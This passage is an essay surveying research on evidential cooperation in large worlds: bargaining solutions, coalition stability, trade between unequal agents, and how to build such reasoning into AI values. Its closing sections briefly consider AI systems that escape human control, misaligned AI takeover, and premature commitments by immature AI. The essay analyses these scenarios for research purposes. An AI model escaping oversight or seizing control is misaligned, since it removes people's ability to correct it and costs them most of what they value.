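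*u*(*t*→*t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t*′|*t*) × *u*(*t*′→*t*).

Here *p*(*t*′|*t*) is the probability she gives to any other agent's being of type *t*′, and *u*(*t*′→*t*) is how much an agent of that type does for her values. The sum runs over all types, including her own. The model assumes that values are separable and that agents of the same type act alike. When *n* is large, what she does for herself hardly matters, and a compromise benefits her values if

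Σ *p*(*t*′|*t*) × (gain from type *t*′) > *p*(*t*|*t*) × (loss from her own type),

where the sum now leaves out her own type. The gain is how much more an agent of another type does for her values under the compromise, and the loss is how much less an agent of her own type does. Doubts about whether a type's members reason as she does can be expressed by lowering the probability for that type. If DiGiovanni is right that we correlate mainly with those who share our values, the left-hand side shrinks and there may be nothing to gain.

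Many compromises can satisfy this condition for every type. To choose among them, Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point, the outcome assumed if no compromise is reached. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's values gives her 1 unit of utility, while *x* units spent on Bob's values in one place give him √(2*x*). If they pursue only their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, which gives her about 11.3 and him about 3.85. Bob gains even though total spending on his values falls from 5 to 3.7, because the spending is split between two places and returns diminish within each.

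Rescaling anyone's utility does not change which outcome maximises the product, so the Nash solution does not require choosing a scale. It also corresponds to maximising some weighted sum, as Oesterheld proposed. Treutlein's main reason for choosing it is that it could be a focal point, a solution that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. It is simple, it follows from a few plausible axioms, and models of bargaining by alternating offers also lead to it. He adds that a Google Scholar search returns over ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival, though he admits that Nash's fame may partly explain this. How often economists on Earth write about a solution is also weak evidence about whether other civilisations would find it obvious.

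A further question is whether agents who reason evidentially would keep to such a compromise. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing her own action while the others' actions stay fixed, so with separable values everyone pursues her own values. In a dependency equilibrium, a player's beliefs about the others can vary with her own action, and each action she plays must have the best expected outcome given that she takes it. Wolfgang Spohn introduced the concept in 2003 to rationalise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, according to *Dependency equilibria* (2024).

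Treutlein extends a theorem of Spohn's to show that any outcome at least as good for every type as the Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution therefore qualifies if the disagreement point is everyone pursuing their own values, but so do many other compromises. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) shows that a typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria, while the space that contains its dependency equilibria has many dimensions. The concept of dependency equilibrium shows that cooperation can be consistent with evidential reasoning, but we can't use it to predict which compromise agents will choose.

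It also assumes that all the players share the same beliefs about how their actions depend on one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes one way such beliefs could arise. Agents that model themselves as part of the universe may favour the hypothesis that another agent is identical to them, because it is simpler, and so come to cooperate. But those agents learn from a history of interaction, which distant agents do not have.

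### How fast the gains shrink

An agent's own existence is evidence that agents like her are common, so she may reasonably think her own type is more likely than others. Treutlein calculates how this affects the gains from a deal between two types with equal resources when each thinks the other is rarer. The figures below, derived from his formulas, show how much each type gains from the Nash solution compared with no deal. The last column assumes that each agent has a billion units of resources.

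| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability. Stuart Armstrong noticed this effect in work on acausal trade and called it a "double decrease". When each type considers the other rarer, the other's help has less expected value, and the best compromise also includes less of that help.

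Logarithmic returns diminish much faster. An agent who spends a thousandth of her billion units on another value system produces two-thirds as much utility for it as she would by spending them all, while losing almost nothing by her own values. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall roughly in proportion to the probability. If returns did not diminish at all and both types had the same opportunities, neither would gain from trade. The case for ECL therefore depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish for the values in question.

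### Baselines and breakaway groups

The Nash solution measures gains from a disagreement point, the outcome if negotiation fails, but ECL involves no negotiation. The natural choice is the outcome in which everyone pursues their own values. Nash proposed another, in which each party picks the fallback that most improves their bargaining position, even if that means threatening harm. Treutlein shows that this can leave a party worse off than if everyone had pursued their own values. He doubts that threats matter for ECL, since nobody makes any explicitly, but he considers the choice of disagreement point unsolved.

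A deal that benefits everyone can also fail because some members would do better in a smaller group. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 units each if they act alone. The first two can help each other and the third, but the third can do little for them. The Nash solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third about 5.67, but the first two would get 5 each if they cooperated only with each other.

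If they left the third player out, they would do what Oesterheld warned against, because their choice would be evidence that stronger agents leave them out too. But this warning applies most strongly to players who do not know their place on the ladder. Players who know that nobody stronger could help them, like the one at the front of the ladder, have little to fear from being excluded, unless they are updateless.

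The problem is worse when cooperation between some agents harms others. Lukas Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL* (2023), describes a game with three players. The first can press a button that costs her and the third player $1 each and gives the second player $3. The second has a similar button that costs her and the third player $1 each and gives the first player $3. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. The third player has a button that costs her $1 and gives each of the others $1. If all three press, the total gain is $3, which is too little to give the first two $2 each without leaving the third with a loss. So the first two do better without the third, who would prefer that nobody cooperated, and Finnveden expects them to exclude her.

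Treutlein analyses a similar case and finds that no outcome is both stable against breakaway groups and at least as good for everyone as each pursuing their own values. He proves that if values are separable, a stable outcome always exists when the baseline allows for the least favourable efficient deals that others might make among themselves. But with that baseline, an agent may have to accept less than if nobody had cooperated.

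### Agents in unequal positions

Finnveden proposes a shared procedure for agents whose options differ. Each agent looks for a joint policy that assigns everyone an action, that everyone expects to gain from, and that is fair and easy to settle on. The agents then have in common the decision to follow this procedure.

In Finnveden's simplest unequal case, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Each believes that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Alice needs more than $2 from Bob to expect a gain, and Bob can send up to $2.50 without expecting a loss. If he sends $2.33, each expects to gain about 17 cents. Finnveden considers this the most natural deal.

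More generally, let *c*(AB) be Alice's acausal influence on Bob as she perceives it, and *c*(BA) his on her. Alice can give up *l*(A) to benefit Bob by *g*(B), and Bob can give up *l*(B) to benefit Alice by *g*(A). If at least one of them can scale their help up or down, a deal that both expect to gain from exists when

*c*(AB) × *c*(BA) × [*g*(A)/*l*(B)] × [*g*(B)/*l*(A)] > 1.

Suppose Alice wants paperclips and Bob wants staples. Alice can make six staples with the resources needed for one paperclip, while Bob can make one paperclip with the resources needed for one staple. A deal can benefit both only if the product of these two ratios and each agent's influence on the other is greater than 1. If each has an influence of 0.1, the product is 6 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.06, so no deal is possible.

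In a large world there are many agents in Alice's position and many in Bob's, so the main loss is again that agents with the same values give things up too. The left-hand side of the condition must be divided by *c*(AA) × *c*(BB), where *c*(AA) and *c*(BB) are the influence that agents in each group have on others in the same group. If both are 0.2, the result is 1.5, and a deal becomes possible. The size of the groups affects the terms of the deal but not whether one exists. If the groups are equally large, each of Bob's kind could give up two to three staples to make the same number of paperclips, for every paperclip that one of Alice's kind gives up. If Alice's group were twice as large, the range would be four to six.

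When both sides are in the same position, this condition reduces to the break-even ratio in the earlier toy model. In Finnveden's version, though, one side's good opportunities can also make up for the other's poor ones. Bob's kind gain nothing in efficiency by making paperclips, but the deal still works because Alice's kind are six times as good at making staples.

The calculation assumes that everyone in a group is in the same situation, and that all the agents know the relevant numbers and know that the others know them. Real agents might disagree even about the size of the groups, since each may take her own existence as evidence that her kind is common. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could work despite much variation and uncertainty, although fair deals would be harder to find. He is less sure whether an agent who makes rough guesses about these matters can treat her decision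 as evidence about agents who carry out the procedure properly.

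## Deciding what to do, and what values to give AI

Agreeing to maximise a compromise among values tells nobody what to do until they know whose values it contains. Some agents cannot take part even if they reason exactly as we do, because no trade would benefit them. Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent must meet to be worth helping:

- She cares about how the world turns out, and not only about her own actions or state of mind.
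- She cares about what happens in regions where other cooperators live.
- Other cooperators can learn enough about her values to act on them.
- Some of those cooperators have the power to serve her values.
- She is better off if everyone cooperates than if nobody does.

### Who can gain from the trade

Requiring agents to care about outcomes seems to exclude many moral views. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, 24% called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, while 44% chose deontology or virtue ethics, which emphasise duties and character. Oesterheld thinks most people who follow moral rules also care about outcomes. Someone who refuses to lie, for example, may also want less lying in the world, and distant agents can help reduce it.

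Caring about distant regions may be the harder requirement to meet. People in rich countries would usually save a child drowning nearby, but they give little to charity and prefer local causes when they do give. Oesterheld imagines an extreme case, the Namuhs, a species that thinks about decision theory even more than humans do but cares only about other Namuhs. They cannot exist under our laws of physics, so nothing we do could matter to them.

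Other agents are hard to help because they are so capable of achieving their goals themselves. Oesterheld imagines a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want each important theorem to be proved somewhere in the multiverse, but who see no value in proving it again. We don't know which theorems they have already proved, and they would probably prove any that we could.

Cooperation may also bring no gains. If a queen wants only paperclips, a king in another universe wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel, then any steel one of them uses for the other's goal sets back their own goal by as much as it advances the other's. If production becomes more efficient as it grows, both do worse by splitting their steel between the two products than by each making only the one they want. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than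 others and many goals are compatible, as when a society is both happy and virtuous.

The most serious doubt is whether we can know what distant agents value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that human values are fragile. An AI with nearly all of them but without our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. If the values of distant agents are just as fragile, well-meant help could be worthless to them. Oesterheld replies that endless repeated happiness would still be far better than a world full of suffering, though he admits his own values may influence this judgement.

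Oesterheld's better reply is that a cooperator does not need to get any one group's values exactly right. If the values of evolved agents fill a continuous region, an attempt to help one group that slightly misses will help another, but if they form small, isolated clusters, it will help nobody. Oesterheld suspects that a large multiverse fills most of the gaps we see between values on Earth, for example with a book much like the Bible that requires fasting during Ramadan, because many of those gaps are accidents of history.

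### Guessing what distant agents want

Cooperators can study the values of people on Earth or the processes that produce values anywhere, such as biological and cultural evolution. Oesterheld suggests combining the two by starting from human attitudes and asking which of them evolution would tend to favour elsewhere. For example, hardly any aliens will care about the United States, but many probably care about the welfare of others who are innocent and able to return favours.

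The relevant values are the ones these agents hold about places far from them, which may differ from what they want at home. For example, a person might support legal cannabis but be uneasy if her daughter smoked it, and only her support for legalisation bears on how strangers should live. Almost no one has studied what people want for alien civilisations, so Oesterheld uses research on attitudes to the distant future.

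Paul Bain and colleagues asked people how changes such as legalising marijuana or limiting climate change would affect society by 2050. Participants expected both good and bad effects, but only the expectation that a policy would make people more caring and moral reliably predicted their support for it. Expected effects on crime, poverty or technology mattered much less.

If distant agents are similar, they may care more about whether our descendants are kind than about whether they are rich. Oesterheld treats the finding as an illustration and would not act on it yet. The study did not ask about welfare directly, so participants may have valued kindness as a sign of it. Attitudes to future humans may not carry over to aliens, and results in social psychology often fail to replicate.

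Surveys of people who already accept this style of reasoning have a different weakness. On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem was about ten times as popular as CDT's. Users were also overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. But they belong to one small community with a shared history, and early adopters may be as unrepresentative as the computer users of 1970. Many cooperators elsewhere may be AI systems or computer emulations of brains rather than evolved creatures. Oesterheld calls the evidence from such surveys very weak.

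Weak evidence makes wishful thinking easier, especially if we try to serve what agents would want after reflection. Oesterheld could tell himself that environmentalists would support intervening in nature if they thought about the suffering of wild animals. Environmentalists could tell themselves that he would want to spread nature to other planets if he spent more time admiring it. He calls this "superrationalizing" and proposes idealising people's values only in ways they would accept. That is fair in principle, but it requires even more knowledge about distant agents.

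### What people should do differently

Oesterheld recommends two kinds of action that require little of this knowledge. One is to prepare for better-informed successors by researching ECL, telling others about it and influencing how AI systems reason. The other is to promote things that a wide range of agents would want.

Suppose many agents care about justice and welfare, and each also has separate loyalties. They can all gain by moving resources from those loyalties to their shared concerns. Loyalties also tend to cancel out, because many people dislike the nations or religions that others love. But the argument fails for agents who care only about their own group, and for those who put their own needs first until those needs are met.

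Oesterheld applies this to Jonathan Haidt's theory that morality rests on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. He argues that care and fairness can extend to anyone, whereas people usually direct loyalty, obedience and reverence towards their own group. He therefore favours spreading care and fairness, which liberals emphasise, though he notes that people disagree about what is fair. The people most interested in ECL are mostly liberal, so this conclusion deserves the suspicion he recommends for convenient idealisations.

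His advice against a tug-of-war over values is less partisan. Suppose a woman cares more about suffering than most cooperators do, and her society gives suffering an average amount of attention. If she campaigns to shift attention from nature or happiness to suffering, that is evidence that agents who care less about suffering are campaigning in the opposite direction elsewhere. She should therefore stop promoting her values at the expense of theirs. Campaigning may still be worthwhile if her society's values are far from the cooperators' average, because everyone can then campaign for the average.

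For similar reasons, Oesterheld would encourage people with a single moral principle, including utilitarians like himself, to give weight to other values. He also favours moral reflection, but less confidently. Many people support reflection because they expect it to prove them right, but it cannot do that for everyone. Debate also sometimes drives people further apart.

ECL also gives people a reason to promote ordinary cooperation between others. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If each player's values are equally common among distant cooperators, an outsider who practises ECL should care about the players' combined payoff, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. She therefore has a reason to persuade either player to cooperate, even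 if she has no personal interest in the game.

A player who practises ECL should likewise cooperate in a single round, even against someone who has never heard of ECL. But if they play repeatedly, cooperating unconditionally would encourage the other player to defect every time. The ECL player may do better to punish some defections, since she would rather both players cooperated than only she did.

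Nobody can work out the full compromise for every decision, so people need simple rules. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, the sequel to Gloor's introduction, proposes that they help other cooperators' values considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and avoid harming those values for small gains. Rules can favour some values without anyone noticing. For example, people whose priorities are popular may support whatever most value systems like and assume that everyone else reasons just as crudely. But they accept crude reasoning only because it favours their own values, and people with unusual values have no such motive.

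The opposite mistake is to support a popular project without asking whether one is especially well placed to help a neglected value system. People with unusual values who make this mistake have little reason to expect distant agents to consider their values more carefully.

### How much priorities would change

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden writes that the case for cooperation on Earth is clearest between people who want the long-term future to contain as much good as possible and people who mainly want it to contain less suffering. Members of both groups already think about ECL in similar ways. He suggests that they help each other when doing so takes little sacrifice, choose work more by what they are good at, and avoid projects that would badly harm the other group's aims.

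How much weight people should give to others' values depends on how much more their decisions correlate with those of people who share their values than with those of people who don't. Finnveden treats his decisions as at least 10% as much evidence about the decisions of people with different values as about those of people who share his, after allowing for his uncertainty about the correlations. He concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about the other group's values as about his own.

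He also thinks preventing suffering may deserve more weight, because aliens are more likely to share our dislike of suffering than our detailed hopes for a good future. If ten times as many agents shared the dislike of suffering, but correlated with us half as strongly on average, preventing suffering would become five times as valuable.

If ECL led us to give weight to alien values, preventing human extinction would become less valuable, since aliens or another species from Earth might settle some of the space we left empty. Finnveden guesses that aliens would leave empty a third of the space we could reach first, and that there is a one in three chance that no other intelligent species would evolve on Earth. On these guesses, only about a tenth of the space would go unused on average, so preventing extinction would lose up to nine-tenths of its value if we cared as much about alien values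 as our own. But he would be surprised if ECL justified giving a random alien civilisation's values more than half the weight of ours, and at that weight at least half the value would remain.

His figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, ECL would mostly shift people's existing priorities and rarely reverse them. Finnveden expects ECL to matter more for future decision-makers, who will know more about which values exist and will be deciding how to use much of the reachable universe. If AI systems make those decisions or advise on them, the values and reasoning people give them now could matter a great deal.

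### Three ways to build ECL into an AI

Ordinary work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act on human values, already benefits distant cooperators to the extent that they want what humans want. Oesterheld illustrates why this may not be enough with a civilisation of happy, law-abiding, artistic aliens who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent creatures every year. Many people who care about distant aliens at all would find such a civilisation appalling, and many distant agents might feel the same about a human future that continued our treatment of animals.

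One option is to concentrate on preventing outcomes that are bad under nearly all value systems, such as war, extinction and widespread suffering. People agree much more about which futures are terrible than about which is best. This option also risks little if ECL is wrong, because we want to avoid these outcomes anyway. Making an AI avoid the worst outcomes may be easier than making it fully share human values, but Oesterheld found in 2017 that concrete work on avoiding them had proved difficult, and he did not expect it to be a top priority.

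A more ambitious option is to make the compromise utility function itself the AI's goal. Its designers would specify how the AI should identify cooperators in its model of the world, work out what they want and combine the results. Oesterheld thinks this is about as hard as doing the same for human values. Identifying cooperators might even be easier than identifying humans, because a description of how an agent reasons could be shorter than a description of a species.

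But few people would agree to give an AI such a goal. If ECL is mistaken, the AI would spend resources on the values of aliens who gave nothing in return, and it would have no reason to stop, because serving those values would be its goal. Even if ECL is correct, an error in specifying the compromise could have a similar effect.

Oesterheld therefore prefers to give the AI good values and ensure it reasons well about decision theory, so that it can find the compromise itself. Such an AI could correct our mistakes, and if it discovered that there were no distant agents, it could stop trying to help them. If DiGiovanni is right to doubt that ECL should guide humans or early AI systems, an AI that reasons well can reach the same conclusion, whereas an AI with a fixed compromise as its goal would keep pursuing that compromise.

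This option requires knowing what good reasoning is and how to produce it in an AI, and philosophers still disagree about decision theory. Designers may never explicitly write a decision theory into a system, because its way of making decisions can result from other design choices. They would have to find out how those choices affect its decisions. Oesterheld considered this work neglected and potentially among the most effective available to altruists.

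### Why the AI's own values still matter

Oesterheld shows that an AI's initial values matter even if every AI that reasons well will adopt the same compromise. Suppose *m* equally powerful civilisations each build an AI, and all the AIs join the compromise. The values that one civilisation gives its AI then determine 1/*m* of the values that each of the *m* AIs pursues. The civilisation's total influence is *m* × 1/*m* = 1, the same as if it had determined all the values of one AI, and gains from trade make that influence worth more.

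For example, one of a thousand civilisations might carelessly build an AI that wants only paperclips. If that AI joined the compromise, all thousand AIs would give a thousandth of the weight to paperclips and none to what the careless civilisation had wanted. Oesterheld considers whether the AIs would still give weight to the civilisations that originally held power, but he regards this as an intuition without an argument behind it and would not rely on it.

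Designers could also give an AI fallback values, which it would adopt only if the attempt to give it the intended values failed. Oesterheld suggests choosing fallback values that are easy to trade with, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls value porosity. The AI would not pursue what humans want, but it could still make deals that greatly benefited other civilisations. Treutlein's calculations suggest that gains from trade are larger when returns diminish quickly, so an AI that soon had nearly all it wanted would be a better partner than one that always wanted more paperclips.

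### Cooperative AI without human control

Nguyen and Aldred conclude more broadly that people should try to make AI systems cooperative towards other values, whether or not the systems are aligned with ours. This does not require detailed knowledge of alien values. For instance, agents who think about ECL probably prefer more resources to fewer and would welcome more opportunities to trade.

Some reasons to want this don't depend on ECL. Forethought's *Project Ideas* describes a time when AI systems have escaped human control but people could still stop them from taking over. A settlement might then leave both sides better off than a conflict would. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* adds that some morally desirable properties may be about as easy to train into an AI as obedience. Training for several such properties would give people more than one chance of a tolerable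 result.

To estimate how much ECL adds to the case, Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, compares helping a random distant civilisation with helping our own values. Let *f* be the average overlap between our values and other civilisations' values, where 1 means that we care about theirs as much as our own. Without ECL, a benefit to a random civilisation is worth *f* times as much to us as the same benefit to our own values. With ECL, it is worth

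*f* + (1 − *f*) × *b*/*a*,

where *a* is our average acausal influence on civilisations that share our values and *b* is our average influence on those that do not.

Finnveden thinks there is a one in three chance that his values will turn out to be simple, in which case he guesses an overlap of a third. Otherwise he guesses 10%. Together these make *f* about 0.18. He also guesses that *b* is a third of *a*. On these figures, ECL raises the value of helping a random civilisation by a factor of roughly 2.5, from 0.18 to about 0.45. He has little confidence in the numbers and suspects that a more careful estimate would give a factor between 1.5 and 10.

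If our choices are almost no evidence about what agents with different values choose, *b*/*a* is close to zero and ECL adds almost nothing. It also adds little for people who already care a lot about alien values, because for them making AI cooperative is worthwhile anyway.

These figures leave out civilisations controlled by misaligned AI, whose values differ greatly from those its creators intended. Finnveden is unsure whether ECL gives us a reason to help such systems. They probably differ from us more than evolved aliens do, both in their minds and in the choices they face, so our decisions are weaker evidence about theirs. He also doubts that they control many more civilisations than evolved species do, so including them would at most double the value of helping distant civilisations.

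Even if the correlation is strong enough, Finnveden does not think it would make preventing an AI takeover much less important. It might be slightly good for an AI on Earth to pursue values that distant AI systems share, but we would lose most of what we care about. Designers could instead try to ensure that if an AI did become misaligned, it would have values that distant AI systems approved of. He finds it very hard to tell which such changes would do more good than harm.

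A misaligned AI that practised ECL might also treat humans better. It could leave us a solar system to live in, because this would be evidence that distant agents were promoting its values. But this requires distant agents who care specifically about preserving civilisations like ours, and who value that more than anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources.

### The danger of starting too early

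An AI might cause lasting harm by reasoning about these questions before it can reason about them well. Finnveden mentions commitment races, in which each party hurries to commit before the others, hoping for a better deal but risking a worse outcome for everyone. An AI might also learn too much about distant agents too soon, and so lose acausal influence on them. Finnveden suggests it might be best to keep early AI systems from reasoning about these questions until both they and their makers are better at it.

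This affects when the AI should start looking for a compromise, but it is compatible with Oesterheld's preference for an AI that finds the compromise itself. Finnveden adds that understanding ECL might discourage hasty commitments, because making them is uncooperative. That would be a reason to spread the idea, although careless thinking about it could make hasty commitments more likely.

An AI might also change how it makes decisions. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an agent following EDT would choose to become one that keeps helping the agents it was correlated with at the time of the change. The new agent would look for further evidence about who those agents were, but would not start cooperating with others because of correlations that arose later. If an AI made this change while still immature, the agents it helped would be those that had resembled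 its immature self.
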